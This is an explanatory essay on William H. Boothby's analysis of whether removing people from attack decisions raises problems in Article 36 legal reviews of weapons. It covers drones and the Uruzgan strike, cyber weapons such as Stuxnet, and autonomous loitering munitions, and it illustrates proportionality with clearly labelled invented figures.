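# William H. Boothby on the dehumanization of warfare and the legal review of new weapons

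## What Article 36 requires and what Boothby asked of it

In 2018 William H. Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, published a book chapter titled "Dehumanization: Is There a Legal Problem Under Article 36?" Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains the main rules on attacks in war. It obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review, or a weapon review. Boothby asked whether a weapon could raise a legal problem in this review because people no longer took part in the decision to attack.

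A weapons lawyer has good reason to ask this. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, bans a few weapons by name, but Jevglevskaja notes in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in state arsenals fall only under general rules. Those rules are abstract and have little effect until someone in a particular state applies them to a particular device. When a technology has no specific treaty, reviewers are the first to apply the law to it, often years before it has hurt anyone. If taking people out of attack decisions is unlawful, a reviewer ought to be able to say which rule it breaks.

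Boothby retired in July 2011 as an air commodore and the Royal Air Force's Deputy Director of Legal Services. His doctoral thesis became *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009), a book on which weapons states may use. A second book, *The Law of Targeting* (2012), dealt with what they may attack. He also served in the expert groups that produced international manuals on air and missile warfare and on cyber warfare. By 2019, when his *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* appeared, he was teaching in Australia, Denmark and Geneva.

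### Dehumanization as the removal of people

*Dehumanization of Warfare* (Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer, 2018), the collection that contains Boothby's chapter, uses the word "dehumanization", which is also in the chapter's title, to mean removing humans on the attacking side from the navigation, command and decision-making of unmanned systems, and so from taking part in hostilities. The word usually means treating or regarding people as less than human, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) explains. Wartime propaganda about an enemy is a familiar example of this usual sense.

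Boothby's own word for this is "depersonalisation". He had distinguished it from distance in "Some legal challenges posed by remote attack", an article in *New technologies and warfare* (2012), an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross. When a pilot flies an armed drone from another continent, there is still a person who chose to fire and whom a court could hold to account. That person becomes hard to find when a machine selects the target, or when nobody can establish who launched a cyber attack. Boothby suspected that this caused the legal difficulty and that distance had little to do with it.

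### The wording of Article 36

Article 36, a single sentence, requires a state to review a weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". These stages run from early research until the armed forces take the weapon into service, so the duty applies to states that only buy weapons as well as those that design them. Early review also allows a lawyer to object while engineers can still change the design. According to a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, Article 36 applies again if a state modifies a weapon after its first review.

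The state must examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". In September 2016 Boothby spoke on the regulation of weapons at a round table in Sanremo, Italy, and De Vidts and Beruto (2017) published the talk in *Weapons and the International Rule of Law*. He said he had revised his definition of a weapon to include any object, system or other capability that someone uses, intends or designs to injure or damage an enemy party to a conflict. He meant the definition to be wide enough to cover computer code. "Means" extends to the equipment around the weapon, and in the 2012 article Boothby counts the aircraft that carries a missile as part of the means of warfare. "Method" refers to the way a force uses its weapons, so an old missile used in a new arrangement can still need a review. This last term may be the most useful of the three for his question, because taking people out of an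 attack is more a way of organising the attack than a piece of hardware.

The reviewer then decides whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* quotes, confines the inquiry to the weapon's "normal or expected use", so a state need not predict every possible misuse. Without that limit, every weapon could fail the review, because a soldier can turn any rifle on a civilian. Because the test covers "some" circumstances as well as "all", a reviewer who finds that a weapon would be lawful in open country but unlawful in a town should include both findings in the review. The state can then restrict where its forces may use the weapon. A weapon fails outright only if it has no lawful use.

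Whether states outside the Protocol owe the same duty is less settled. Jevglevskaja counted 174 states parties when she wrote. The United States was not among them, although it had signed the Protocol and does review its weapons. At Sanremo, Boothby said that all states have a legal obligation to review new weapons and that too few comply. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an older article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, offers an argument for his position. It holds that Article 36 made no new law, because a state that accepts a ban on certain weapons must in good faith find out whether its own new weapon is one of them. That seems right, but it supports a duty to review weapons and gives little indication of how thorough the review must be. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still treats the provision's status in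 customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, as something to be examined.

Article 36 leaves much open, even for the states bound by it. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews notes that the article does not prescribe a procedure, though the commentary infers that each state must set one up.

### The criteria a reviewer applies

In the Sanremo talk, Boothby went through the rules that determine whether a weapon is lawful. International law prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, by which he meant harm with no corresponding military purpose or benefit. The reviewer has to weigh the injury against the military benefit to the user, so a terrible wound does not by itself make a weapon unlawful.

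Another rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon breaks this rule if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot reasonably limit its effects to one. The defect must lie in the weapon, so poor aim on a particular occasion does not count.

The environmental rules come from two treaties. A 1976 UN convention prohibits states from using the environment as a weapon, for instance by manipulating natural processes to harm an enemy. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons that their users intend, or may expect, to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Boothby described a weaker obligation for states that have not joined the Protocol, which must have due regard to the environment as a civilian object.

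Finally, the reviewer looks for a treaty on the particular kind of weapon, such as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The result can depend on which state is conducting the review, because Article 36 refers to the law that applies to that state. A party to the 1997 Ottawa Convention must reject an anti-personnel landmine. A state that has accepted only the mine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments later took up autonomous weapons, must check whether the mine meets certain restrictions. Two states can therefore review the same mine properly and reach opposite results. In Boothby's view, expert manuals, including those he helped write, are not law, so they can only restate existing legal criteria, not add new ones.

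Blinding lasers are a good test of the list. Peter Herby of the Norwegian Red Cross, who spoke after Boothby at Sanremo, recalled that by the late 1980s several states were well advanced in developing lasers to blind soldiers, or systems that could attack both battlefield sensors and the human eye. A reviewer who received such a weapon in 1990 would probably have passed it on discrimination, because the beam goes where the operator points it and leaves nothing behind in the ground. The environmental rules would have raised no problem, and no treaty yet dealt with such weapons. The decision would therefore have depended on unnecessary suffering, which the reviewer could have argued either way. Blindness is permanent and armies had given little thought to how victims would live, but promoters presented the weapon as "non-lethal", and a blinded soldier can no longer fight. According to the ICRC's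 *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the experts whom the ICRC consulted were divided on whether existing law already made such use illegal, but the vast majority thought a specific rule advisable. States adopted a ban in 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, which settles the question for reviewers in states that have accepted it.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, are harder to reconcile with the rule against indiscriminate weapons. Herby reported that some of the most widely used bomblets had failed to explode in tests at rates of up to 38 per cent. Laos was left with an estimated 80 million unexploded bomblets, which account for most of the roughly 20,000 casualties from unexploded munitions there since 1974. Herby asked whether states should ever have approved such weapons, given their wide-area effects and the foreseeable contamination. A review is most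 useful in cases like this, where the failure rate was available before the weapon reached a battlefield.

However, a laboratory can measure a weapon's failure rate and accuracy on a bench, and roughly what kind of wound it inflicts. None of the criteria on Boothby's list concerns who decides to fire, or whether anyone does. The absence of a person making that decision will matter to the reviewer only if it makes a weapon fail one of the listed tests, or if a review has to go beyond them.

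### Weapons law and targeting law

Those criteria come from weapons law, the rules on which weapons a state may use at all. Targeting law governs whom and what a force may attack, and with what care. A rifle is lawful under weapons law, but a soldier who shoots prisoners with it commits a crime under targeting law. Boothby's writing generally keeps the two apart. His 2019 book has one chapter on regulating new weapon technologies and another on the conduct of hostilities. The conduct of hostilities chapter deals with precautions in attack, which are the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to verify targets, keep civilian harm down and call off unlawful attacks.

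Lawyers disagree on whether a weapon review has to take those precautions into account. Some argue that it should not, because whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians depends on the place, the time and the value of the target. A lawyer in a defence ministry cannot know these years in advance, but the commander should know them at the time of the attack. On this view, the reviewer certifies the weapon and leaves decisions about its use to the commander, much as the "normal or expected use" standard implies.

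The first argument for including them is that Article 36 refers to prohibitions in "this Protocol", without singling out the articles on weapons, and Article 57 is in the Protocol. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC treats this as the plain reading and says that a state must assess a new weapon in light of the Protocol's provisions and any other applicable rule. In its factsheet, the ICRC likewise says reviewers must consider the rules on the conduct of hostilities.

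The disagreement makes almost no difference for a rifle, because a soldier using one can still take every precaution the law demands. It begins to matter when a weapon's design determines which precautions anyone can take. If a reviewer leaves the question to "the user", but the machine chooses its target after its operators can no longer intervene, there may be nobody able to take those precautions.

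Boothby's position is wider than his list of criteria suggests. In the 2012 article he wrote that a means or method of warfare is likely to be legally unacceptable if it precludes the evaluative precautions, which are those that require a judgement, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, rather than just recognition of a target. At Sanremo he went further, saying that an autonomous weapon that seeks out its own targets on the offensive "should fail a weapon review" because, as far as was known, the technology of the time could not make the judgements required by Article 57, which is a targeting rule.

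He also used a less direct route. In the 2012 article's discussion of reviewing cyber weapons, he counts whether planners can know enough about the target computer to take precautions as part of deciding whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. This keeps the review formally inside weapons law but stretches the category of indiscriminate weapons. A weapon might hit the tank it was built to hit every time and still be unable to detect a school bus beside it. Calling such a weapon indiscriminate by nature seems strained. The more obvious objection is that nobody can judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The wording of Article 36 allows a reviewer to raise that objection openly.

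Boothby's verb, "precludes", suggests a workable middle position. The reviewer can find out whether the weapon leaves anyone able to take proper care, even without knowing whether a commander will do so. How hard the later cases are depends a good deal on whether one accepts this position. A reviewer who considered only the hardware could approve a machine that recognises tanks reliably, but one who also had to consider precautions would need to know who will judge the danger to civilians, when, and on what information.

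### The order of the chapter

The section headings of Boothby's chapter move from a general question to particular technologies. After an introduction, he spends about a page at most on whether the depersonalisation of warfare raises legal issues "per se". He then discusses the relation between ethics and law, the law that Article 36 reviews must apply and, briefly, the review criteria. Finally, he tests three technologies against those criteria. He gives remotely piloted aircraft about a page, autonomous weapon systems about seven and cyber weapons about five, which suggests that he found remotely piloted aircraft the easiest to assess.

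The reasoning credited to Boothby on these technologies comes mainly from the 2012 article rather than the chapter. The article covers the same three technologies in the same order, but the two works are six years apart, and he was still revising his views in that time, as shown by the new definition of a weapon he announced at Sanremo.

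## Remotely piloted aircraft and cyber weapons, where a person decides from far away

A remotely piloted aircraft, or drone, is flown by a crew on the ground. For a US Air Force Predator, a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence analyst watch the battlefield through the aircraft's cameras from a ground station in the United States, and they can still hold fire. Because people still decide on the attack, a lawyer can examine the effect of distance alone.

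### The duties of a distant crew

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions in attack:

- Take constant care to spare civilians throughout a military operation.
- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United Kingdom reads "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.
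- Choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it.
- Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
- Give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
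- Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, attack the one that is likely to endanger civilians least.

In *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, Boothby holds that a drone crew owes all of these duties, as a pilot in a cockpit does. The article addresses most of them to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and it makes no exception for those who do so from another continent. Boothby also cites the British military manual, under which responsibility for precautions depends on whether a person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds. Such a person could be a commander-in-chief or a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A drone operator who is free to hold fire also has such discretion.

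In a footnote, Boothby leaves open whether having no pilot on board makes the duties easier or harder to perform. The answer depends on whether a pilot could have seen the target directly, whether that view would have improved the decision, and how much enemy fire or anything else would have distracted the pilot. A drone crew can watch a road for hours in safety, but only through a camera.

### Uruzgan and the significance of errors

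Boothby's example of a drone operation that went wrong is an attack in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, in which US forces killed as many as 23 civilians and injured 12. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), a Predator crew in Nevada tracked three vehicles for three and a half hours. The crew led an Army Special Forces commander, who was seven miles away and could not see the vehicles, to believe that they carried only armed insurgents, when they carried more than 30 civilians. The military investigation found that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also blames the command posts that should have analysed the crew's reports.

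At Uruzgan, the missiles and rockets came from a manned Kiowa helicopter, not the Predator. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. This makes Uruzgan an awkward example of remote attack. The distant crew failed to verify the target properly, and the nearby helicopter crew acted on that mistake, opening fire before they saw enough to suspend the attack.

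Boothby argues that errors in such cases do not make a method of attack unlawful if forces can use it lawfully. The aftermath of Uruzgan supports him. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more, asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew and ordered changes to training. These steps make sense only if better-prepared people could have used the same aircraft properly.

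The implications are less clear if errors are common. Just Security, a law and policy website, reported that Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked from classified data, found that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010–2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by manned aircraft. Lewis's summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, adds that casualties per incident were close to the same for both. Presumably drone strikes went wrong more often but hurt about as many people when they did. The Council on Foreign Relations later published an estimate that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian. That estimate combines casualty counts from several sources and more than one war, so Lewis's comparison within Afghanistan is probably the better guide.

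Neither ratio shows how often drones harm civilians. A tenfold difference could be the difference between one strike in a thousand and one in a hundred, or between one in twenty and one in two. The law sets no threshold, and the rule on indiscriminate weapons depends on the source of the errors as well as their number. In a footnote, *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (Boothby, 2013) gives the German V2 rocket as the sort of weapon that would have broken the rule. Its crews could aim a V2 at London but not at a particular factory there, and more training would not have helped. A drone's missile usually goes where the crew sends it, and the mistake at Uruzgan was about who was in the vehicles.

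If errors remain frequent after a force has corrected its training and procedures, they should count against the drone itself, because they are now part of the weapon's normal use, which a reviewer must assess. The reviewer could still approve the drone with a restriction, such as a ban on strikes against vehicles seen only through its camera.

The error rate matters under Article 57 long before that point. A commander who can use either kind of aircraft, and knows that the drone is ten times more likely to harm civilians on this sort of mission, needs a good reason to choose it. The sort of mission matters because drones may have had the harder tasks. The report that repeated Lewis's figure presented it as evidence that the type of aircraft does not determine the outcome by itself.

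### Distance and depersonalisation

Boothby treats the drone as part of a history of remote attack that began before the longbow. Archers could kill from beyond the reach of a sword, and artillery and bombers later greatly extended the range. Modern weapons law has no rule against attacking from too far away. Boothby recalls in a footnote that Idomeneus, a warrior in Homer's *Iliad*, scorns men who fight at a distance, and he suggests that present misgivings about remote warfare may come from this heroic ideal.

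The archer was usually in some danger, while a crew in Nevada is in none. That difference may well matter morally, but none of the precautions in Article 57 requires attackers to put themselves at risk, and greater safety might give them time to take more care.

The Uruzgan strike supports Boothby's conclusion that depersonalisation, not distance, creates the legal difficulty, because investigators could still identify who was responsible. They traced the false identification to a particular crew and the failure to question it to particular command posts. Distance mattered because it limited what people knew, and the law already deals with that through the duty to verify.

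The anonymity of cyber attackers is a serious obstacle for a court. It is less of an obstacle for a weapon reviewer, because the reviewer's own state knows who will launch the attack and can require that person to take precautions. The reviewer's main difficulty is determining whether anyone can know enough about the target to take those precautions.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Precautions in attack apply only to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Boothby judges whether a cyber operation is violent by its consequences. He defines a cyber attack as the use of one computer to target another and so cause death, injury, damage or destruction.

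By this standard, the defacement of Estonian websites in 2007 was not an attack, but Stuxnet, a computer worm that became known in 2010, probably was. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran* describes how the worm could damage uranium centrifuges by repeatedly speeding them up while sending false readings to the operators' displays. Boothby had reason to write "probably", because Iran had not confirmed the reports of damage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, one Iranian official said that Iran had caught the worm before it did harm, while President Ahmadinejad said it had affected a limited number of centrifuges. Even a few broken centrifuges would meet Boothby's definition, but humanitarian law would apply only if there was an armed conflict, which is a separate question.

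Many cyber operations do more than deface a web page but less than break a centrifuge. In 2013 Boothby wrote that if an operation stops a water treatment works and engineers must repair something before it can restart, the operation has caused damage. A temporary shutdown that only causes inconvenience does not count as damage. He treats data as an object that an attacker can damage only when it is critical to the operation of the target system.

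Some states go further and count some operations against a computer's functioning or data as attacks. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand as examples. If any alteration of data were enough, even the Estonian defacements might qualify, which seems too broad. But Boothby's position is harder to defend when a tax authority loses its records than when a home page is vandalised.

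### What a planner must know, and what Stuxnet's planners knew

It is hard to verify a target or minimise harm on a computer one has never seen. Boothby therefore expects the planner of a cyber attack to know the route to the target, how the tool will behave, what depends on the target system, and how the tool will affect the networks in between.

The control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no connection to the internet, so the Stuxnet worm had to arrive on something like a removable drive. The Institute for Science and International Security suggests that staff may have carried it in unknowingly after using infected personal computers. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that researchers at the security company Symantec later traced 12,000 infections to five Iranian organisations, which were attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet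 Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that the outbreak began with ten computers, probably at peripheral facilities. The attackers seem to have chosen these starting points carefully, then relied on the worm's ability to spread and on other people's habits to get it into the plant.

The attackers behind Stuxnet knew far more about how the worm would behave. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, describe its goal as reprogramming industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and hiding the changes from the operators. Each controller has its own configuration, so in Symantec's attack scenario, which the company called speculative, the attackers first had to carry out reconnaissance. The worm looked for a certain number of frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. After three years analysing the code, Ralph Langner's team concluded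 that it had, in his words, "one specific, unique target". The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had built a replica of the Iranian centrifuge array. The attackers could have tested the worm there, whereas few bombs are tested on such a close copy of their target.

Boothby distinguishes three orders of effect to assess what depends on a target. A cyber attack first affects data in the target computer, then the service the computer provides, and then the people who rely on that service. Many people rely on a power station, but few outside the nuclear programme rely on an enrichment plant. This makes Natanz a comparatively easy case, although a planner would still have had to consider whether failing centrifuges could release toxic gas. At the other extreme, Boothby gives the example of a cyber weapon that makes the core of a nuclear power station ignite, which he thinks would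 probably break the Protocol's rule against widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.

The attackers had least control over the networks in between. Stuxnet was written to infect at most three computers from each infected flash drive and to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. MCPmag reports that it had still reached more than 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Almost none of them were its intended targets. Whether this made Stuxnet indiscriminate depends on what happened to those computers.

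CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked legal review from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, considers a similar, imaginary worm that crosses civilian networks and briefly slows each computer. It targets one type of controller, which several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment, and alters the process so that the maintenance machines damage the equipment. Because the user can direct the worm at a military objective, the review concludes that it is not indiscriminate by nature if the civilian computers suffer no more than inconvenience. CCDCOE cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, which reaches the same conclusion about "Stuxnet-like malware".

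That conclusion seems right if the worm behaves on strangers' computers as it did in the laboratory. A reviewer should want evidence that it will, and a way for the attacker to stop it if it doesn't. Stuxnet's expiry date was a weak substitute for a way to stop it, because a worm with an unexpected fault would have kept spreading until 2012.

### Reviewing a cyber tool

A cyber tool needs an Article 36 review if it is a weapon, and for Boothby that again depends on injury or damage. Spying software is not a weapon by this test. Neither is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, if its operator only floods a website with traffic until the site stops responding. The same botnet becomes a weapon if it disables a life-support system and deaths or injuries are foreseeable.

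Existing treaties on particular weapons can also apply to code. Malware that kills when someone performs a normally safe act, such as switching on a computer, might be a booby-trap under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Boothby leaves states to decide whether a death counts if the malware causes it indirectly, for instance by cutting the electricity to a hospital ward.

A reviewer can judge whether a rifle is indiscriminate by nature before anyone has chosen a target, but may be unable to do the same for a general-purpose program that shuts computers down, because its effects depend on which computer it enters and who relies on that computer. A ministry lawyer's advice at the procurement stage may therefore be little more than speculation.

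Boothby proposes reviewing every cyber weapon during development, recording what remains unknown, and having the commander's legal adviser return to weapons law before each operation. He accepts that advice on weapons law and targeting law will then tend to merge. This is a considerable concession, since he usually keeps the two apart, and it strengthens the case for considering precautions in the review itself.

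Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, also asks how a review can include advice on targeting. She raises the practical problems of deciding when a capability counts as "new", when the review should begin, and at what stage testing can usefully inform it. These problems are worse for cyber weapons than for physical ones because a programmer can alter a cyber weapon in an afternoon.

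More recent work partly answers the question of what counts as new. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano note that forces usually tailor cyber tools to one operation and often modify them, so the tools may need repeated reviews, even during hostilities. They follow the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which calls for a new review after significant changes but not after minor ones that don't alter the operational effects. Buchan's example of a significant change is altering software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues intruders into their networks.

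It is less clear who should conduct all these reviews. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. This arrangement, which Vestner and Borgesano recommend as a model for AI systems, gives the lawyer access to the facts about the target. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to assess complex systems, particularly those that use AI. Military test networks known as cyber ranges can help, though Vestner and Borgesano warn that real networks are difficult to simulate faithfully.

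The last problem Jevglevskaja raises, which better testing would not solve, is that a cyber operation can do more harm than a conventional weapon and still escape review, because its effects do not amount to an "attack" as lawyers conventionally understand the word. Under Boothby's definition, a state could field, without review, a tool that stopped a country's card payments for a week, provided that the systems restarted without repairs and no deaths or injuries were foreseeable.

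## Autonomous weapons and whether precautions can be taken in advance

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, Boothby uses "autonomy" only for this selection of targets, so a drone that steers itself to a target its crew has chosen is not autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued 2026) makes the same distinction. By that definition, landmines are crude autonomous weapons. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack, also qualify. Eric Talbot Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars from the air for up to nine hours.

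The person who launches a Harpy knows that it will attack a radar, but not which radar, when, or who will be standing next to it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires somebody to verify the target and weigh the danger to civilians. Boothby asks whether anyone can do that before the launch.

### Boothby's argument

Verifying that the target is a military objective is the easiest of these duties to automate. A tank has a distinctive shape and heat signature, and it is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one settles most of the legal question. Boothby accepts that software may do this well enough to satisfy the duty. He warns in a footnote that an enemy may corrupt the image, interfere with sensors or use decoys and other ruses, so a reviewer would want tests against an opponent who is trying to fool the system. Trucks are harder because, as the ICRC points out, a civilian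 truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they are using it, and it looks the same afterwards.

The evaluative precautions are much harder to mechanise. To judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, someone has to estimate both the harm and the military advantage, then compare them without a common unit. The value of destroying a tank depends on what the tank is doing and how the battle is going. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says that a system learns from precisely labelled examples, while the legal terms may be vague by design. Nobody has a large set of past attacks labelled "proportionate" or "disproportionate" in a way that all competent lawyers would accept.

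Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. Boothby argues that an attacker who uses a machine with nobody watching it is still bound by them, even if the machine cannot feasibly make such judgements, because the attacker chose to do without a human. As a consequence, according to the ICRC, the law may require the attacker to use another available weapon if it would have let a person intervene or give a warning.

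Boothby suggests that planners make the judgements earlier. They may have data on how civilians move through the area that the weapon will search. If the data show that hardly any civilians go there, and this is unlikely to change before the search ends, the planners can decide in advance that attacking any tank in the area would be acceptable, so the weapon only has to recognise tanks.

Deciding on an attack before the weapon arrives is not very new. Jensen cites two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who note that nobody has been able to call back a thrown rock. But a shell lands within a minute or so on a place that somebody picked, while a loitering munition may select where to strike hours later, so the planners' judgement has to remain correct for much longer and over a much larger area.

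It is also hard to value the target in advance, because the planners don't know which tank the weapon will find. The United Kingdom and several other states interpret "military advantage" as the advantage from an attack considered as a whole. On this reading, planners could assess the value of breaking up an armoured column without valuing each tank separately. The ICRC accepts assessing some strikes together, for example when loitering weapons destroy radars as part of one assault on an air defence system, but not unrelated strikes that merely happen during the same flight.

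### The same weapon over a desert and a city

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the search area. A loitering munition searches 100 square kilometres for up to two hours and attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a tank. Its warhead endangers unprotected people within 50 metres, an area of about 0.0079 square kilometres. Its software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 10,000 as a tank.

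| Invented figures | Desert | City |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians per square kilometre | 0.02 | 5,000 |
| Civilians within 50 metres of an average strike | 0.00016 | 39 |
| Civilian vehicles scanned in a full search | 1 | 20,000 |
| False matches expected in a full search | 0.0001 | 2 |

Over the desert, the planners can expect about one civilian in the danger area for every 6,400 strikes. They may be able to reduce that risk further if surveillance shows that herders cross only by day and the mission can fly at night. Destroying almost any tank would justify the risk. More importantly, this holds for every tank the munition might find, because one part of the desert is much like another. The planners have therefore judged proportionality without knowing which tank the munition will attack. If the weapon performs as it did in testing, the mission may well be lawful.

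In the city, an average strike puts 39 civilians in danger. If walls protect four out of five of them, the strike still harms about eight. The recognition software, which looked excellent in the desert, now produces two false matches in a full search. Suppose the city also contains three tanks, all of which the software would recognise, and the weapon comes across real and false matches in random order. Its first target will then be a civilian vehicle about a third of the time.

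These averages are alarming, but the legal problem would remain even if the software never made a mistake. One of the three tanks might be in an empty depot and another beside a bread queue. An attack on the first could be proportionate and an attack on the second grossly excessive, but the planners have to make one decision that covers both. If they launch, nobody will have judged whether the attack that takes place is proportionate. That would breach Article 57, and the breach would be clearer if they could have sent a drone whose crew would look at the street before firing.

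The reviewer does not have to ban the munition because of the city. The approval could carry conditions like these, again with invented numbers:

- The munition may attack only tanks and other objects that are military by nature.
- Planners must have watched the search area at the same hours within the past three days, and it must contain no settlement or road in use.
- The search must end after two hours, and the munition must then disable itself.
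- An operator must be able to call off the attack, and the munition must disable itself if it loses contact.
- Commanders may not use it where fighting nearby is likely to drive civilians into the area.

The ICRC recommends similar limits on targets, duration, area, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians. It reports that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time, though landmines are the notorious exception.

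This result is more permissive than Boothby's remark at Sanremo that offensive autonomous weapons should fail their review. A machine's inability to make judgments matters much less if planners have already made them. Boothby's later wording allows for this. In 2018 he wrote that the review of such a weapon should consider whether the technology and the "intended manner and circumstances of use" make compliance with targeting law possible.

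### Whether judgement before launch is enough

The ICRC agrees that users must assess an autonomous attack before activation, because they do not select the targets afterwards. Under its demanding standard, users must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The desert mission could probably meet this standard, but the city mission could not. Up to this point, therefore, the ICRC and Boothby differ more in tone than in result.

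The ICRC's point about cancellation is a stronger objection. The duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful continues after launch, and the ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. If a family drives into the desert an hour into the search and nobody is watching, nobody will notice that an attack might now be unlawful. It would be strange if attackers could escape the duty by arranging not to watch. Where a data link is feasible, Boothby's advance judgement therefore needs an operator as a backstop. Where it is not, a short search and an automatic shut-off are poor substitutes, and planners should accept them only in places as empty as the desert in the example.

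Jensen disputes the ICRC's position. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not say that a human must perform it, and that machines might in the future perform it as well as people or better, since they do not get frightened, tired or vengeful. He quotes Paul Ney, then the top lawyer at the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. Jensen thinks the law should require the best possible application of its rules, whether by a person or a machine.

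The ICRC replies that the text of Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these are people. That is true but not enough to support the ICRC's position, because a person can discharge a duty with a machine's help. Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through cloud. The pilot never sees the target and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Nobody thinks this is unlawful in itself.

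However, people in a targeting cell, including a lawyer, had already examined the pilot's particular target. The example shows that someone other than the person who releases the weapon can make the judgement, but not that the judgement can be skipped or left to software. Jensen does not claim that current software can make it. He accepts that today's technology lacks humanlike judgement, says that states may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the precautions, and requires every autonomous weapon to be able to cancel or suspend an attack. For a reviewer assessing a loitering munition, his conditions are hardly looser than Boothby's. The two sides disagree about a machine that judges proportionality reliably. Nobody has yet built one, so a reviewer can wait for test results before taking a side.

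### Weapons that change after the review

The job of checking all this falls largely to the reviewer. In the Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* (2024), Jevglevskaja argues that once a weapon selects its own targets, reviewers can no longer presume that its operator will respect targeting law. Her example is a system for attacking hostile ships that misidentifies friendly fishing boats as warships in testing. The reviewer might require an additional system for telling friend from foe, or a human decision before each attack.

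Such conditions assume that the weapon in the field is the same as the one engineers tested, which may not be true of a system that keeps learning after its release. If the munition in the desert example learned to recognise tanks under camouflage nets, it might also begin to mistake farm machinery under tarpaulins for tanks, and the error rate of one in 10,000 would no longer apply. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)*, lists making sure that an adaptive system will remain accurate among the difficulties that traditional reviews hardly face.

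She suggests that a legal adviser near the battlefield could approve small software updates that keep the weapon's behaviour within the scope of the previous review. If a change is substantial, the adviser may lack the manufacturer's documentation, and in an emergency there may be no time to repeat the full review.

The ICRC goes further, arguing that a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after an attack has begun, because its users cannot foresee where it will apply force. It has the same concern about complex swarms, whose collective behavior may be predictable to their designers only as probabilities.

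This is too broad as a verdict on all learning weapons, and Boothby's position seems better. Writing in 2018, he thought it acceptable for a system to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen the limits its operators had set to reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish what the system could learn. That may be impossible for a complex system. The sensible, if crude, condition is then that engineers may train the software freely before the review, but it must not learn during a mission.

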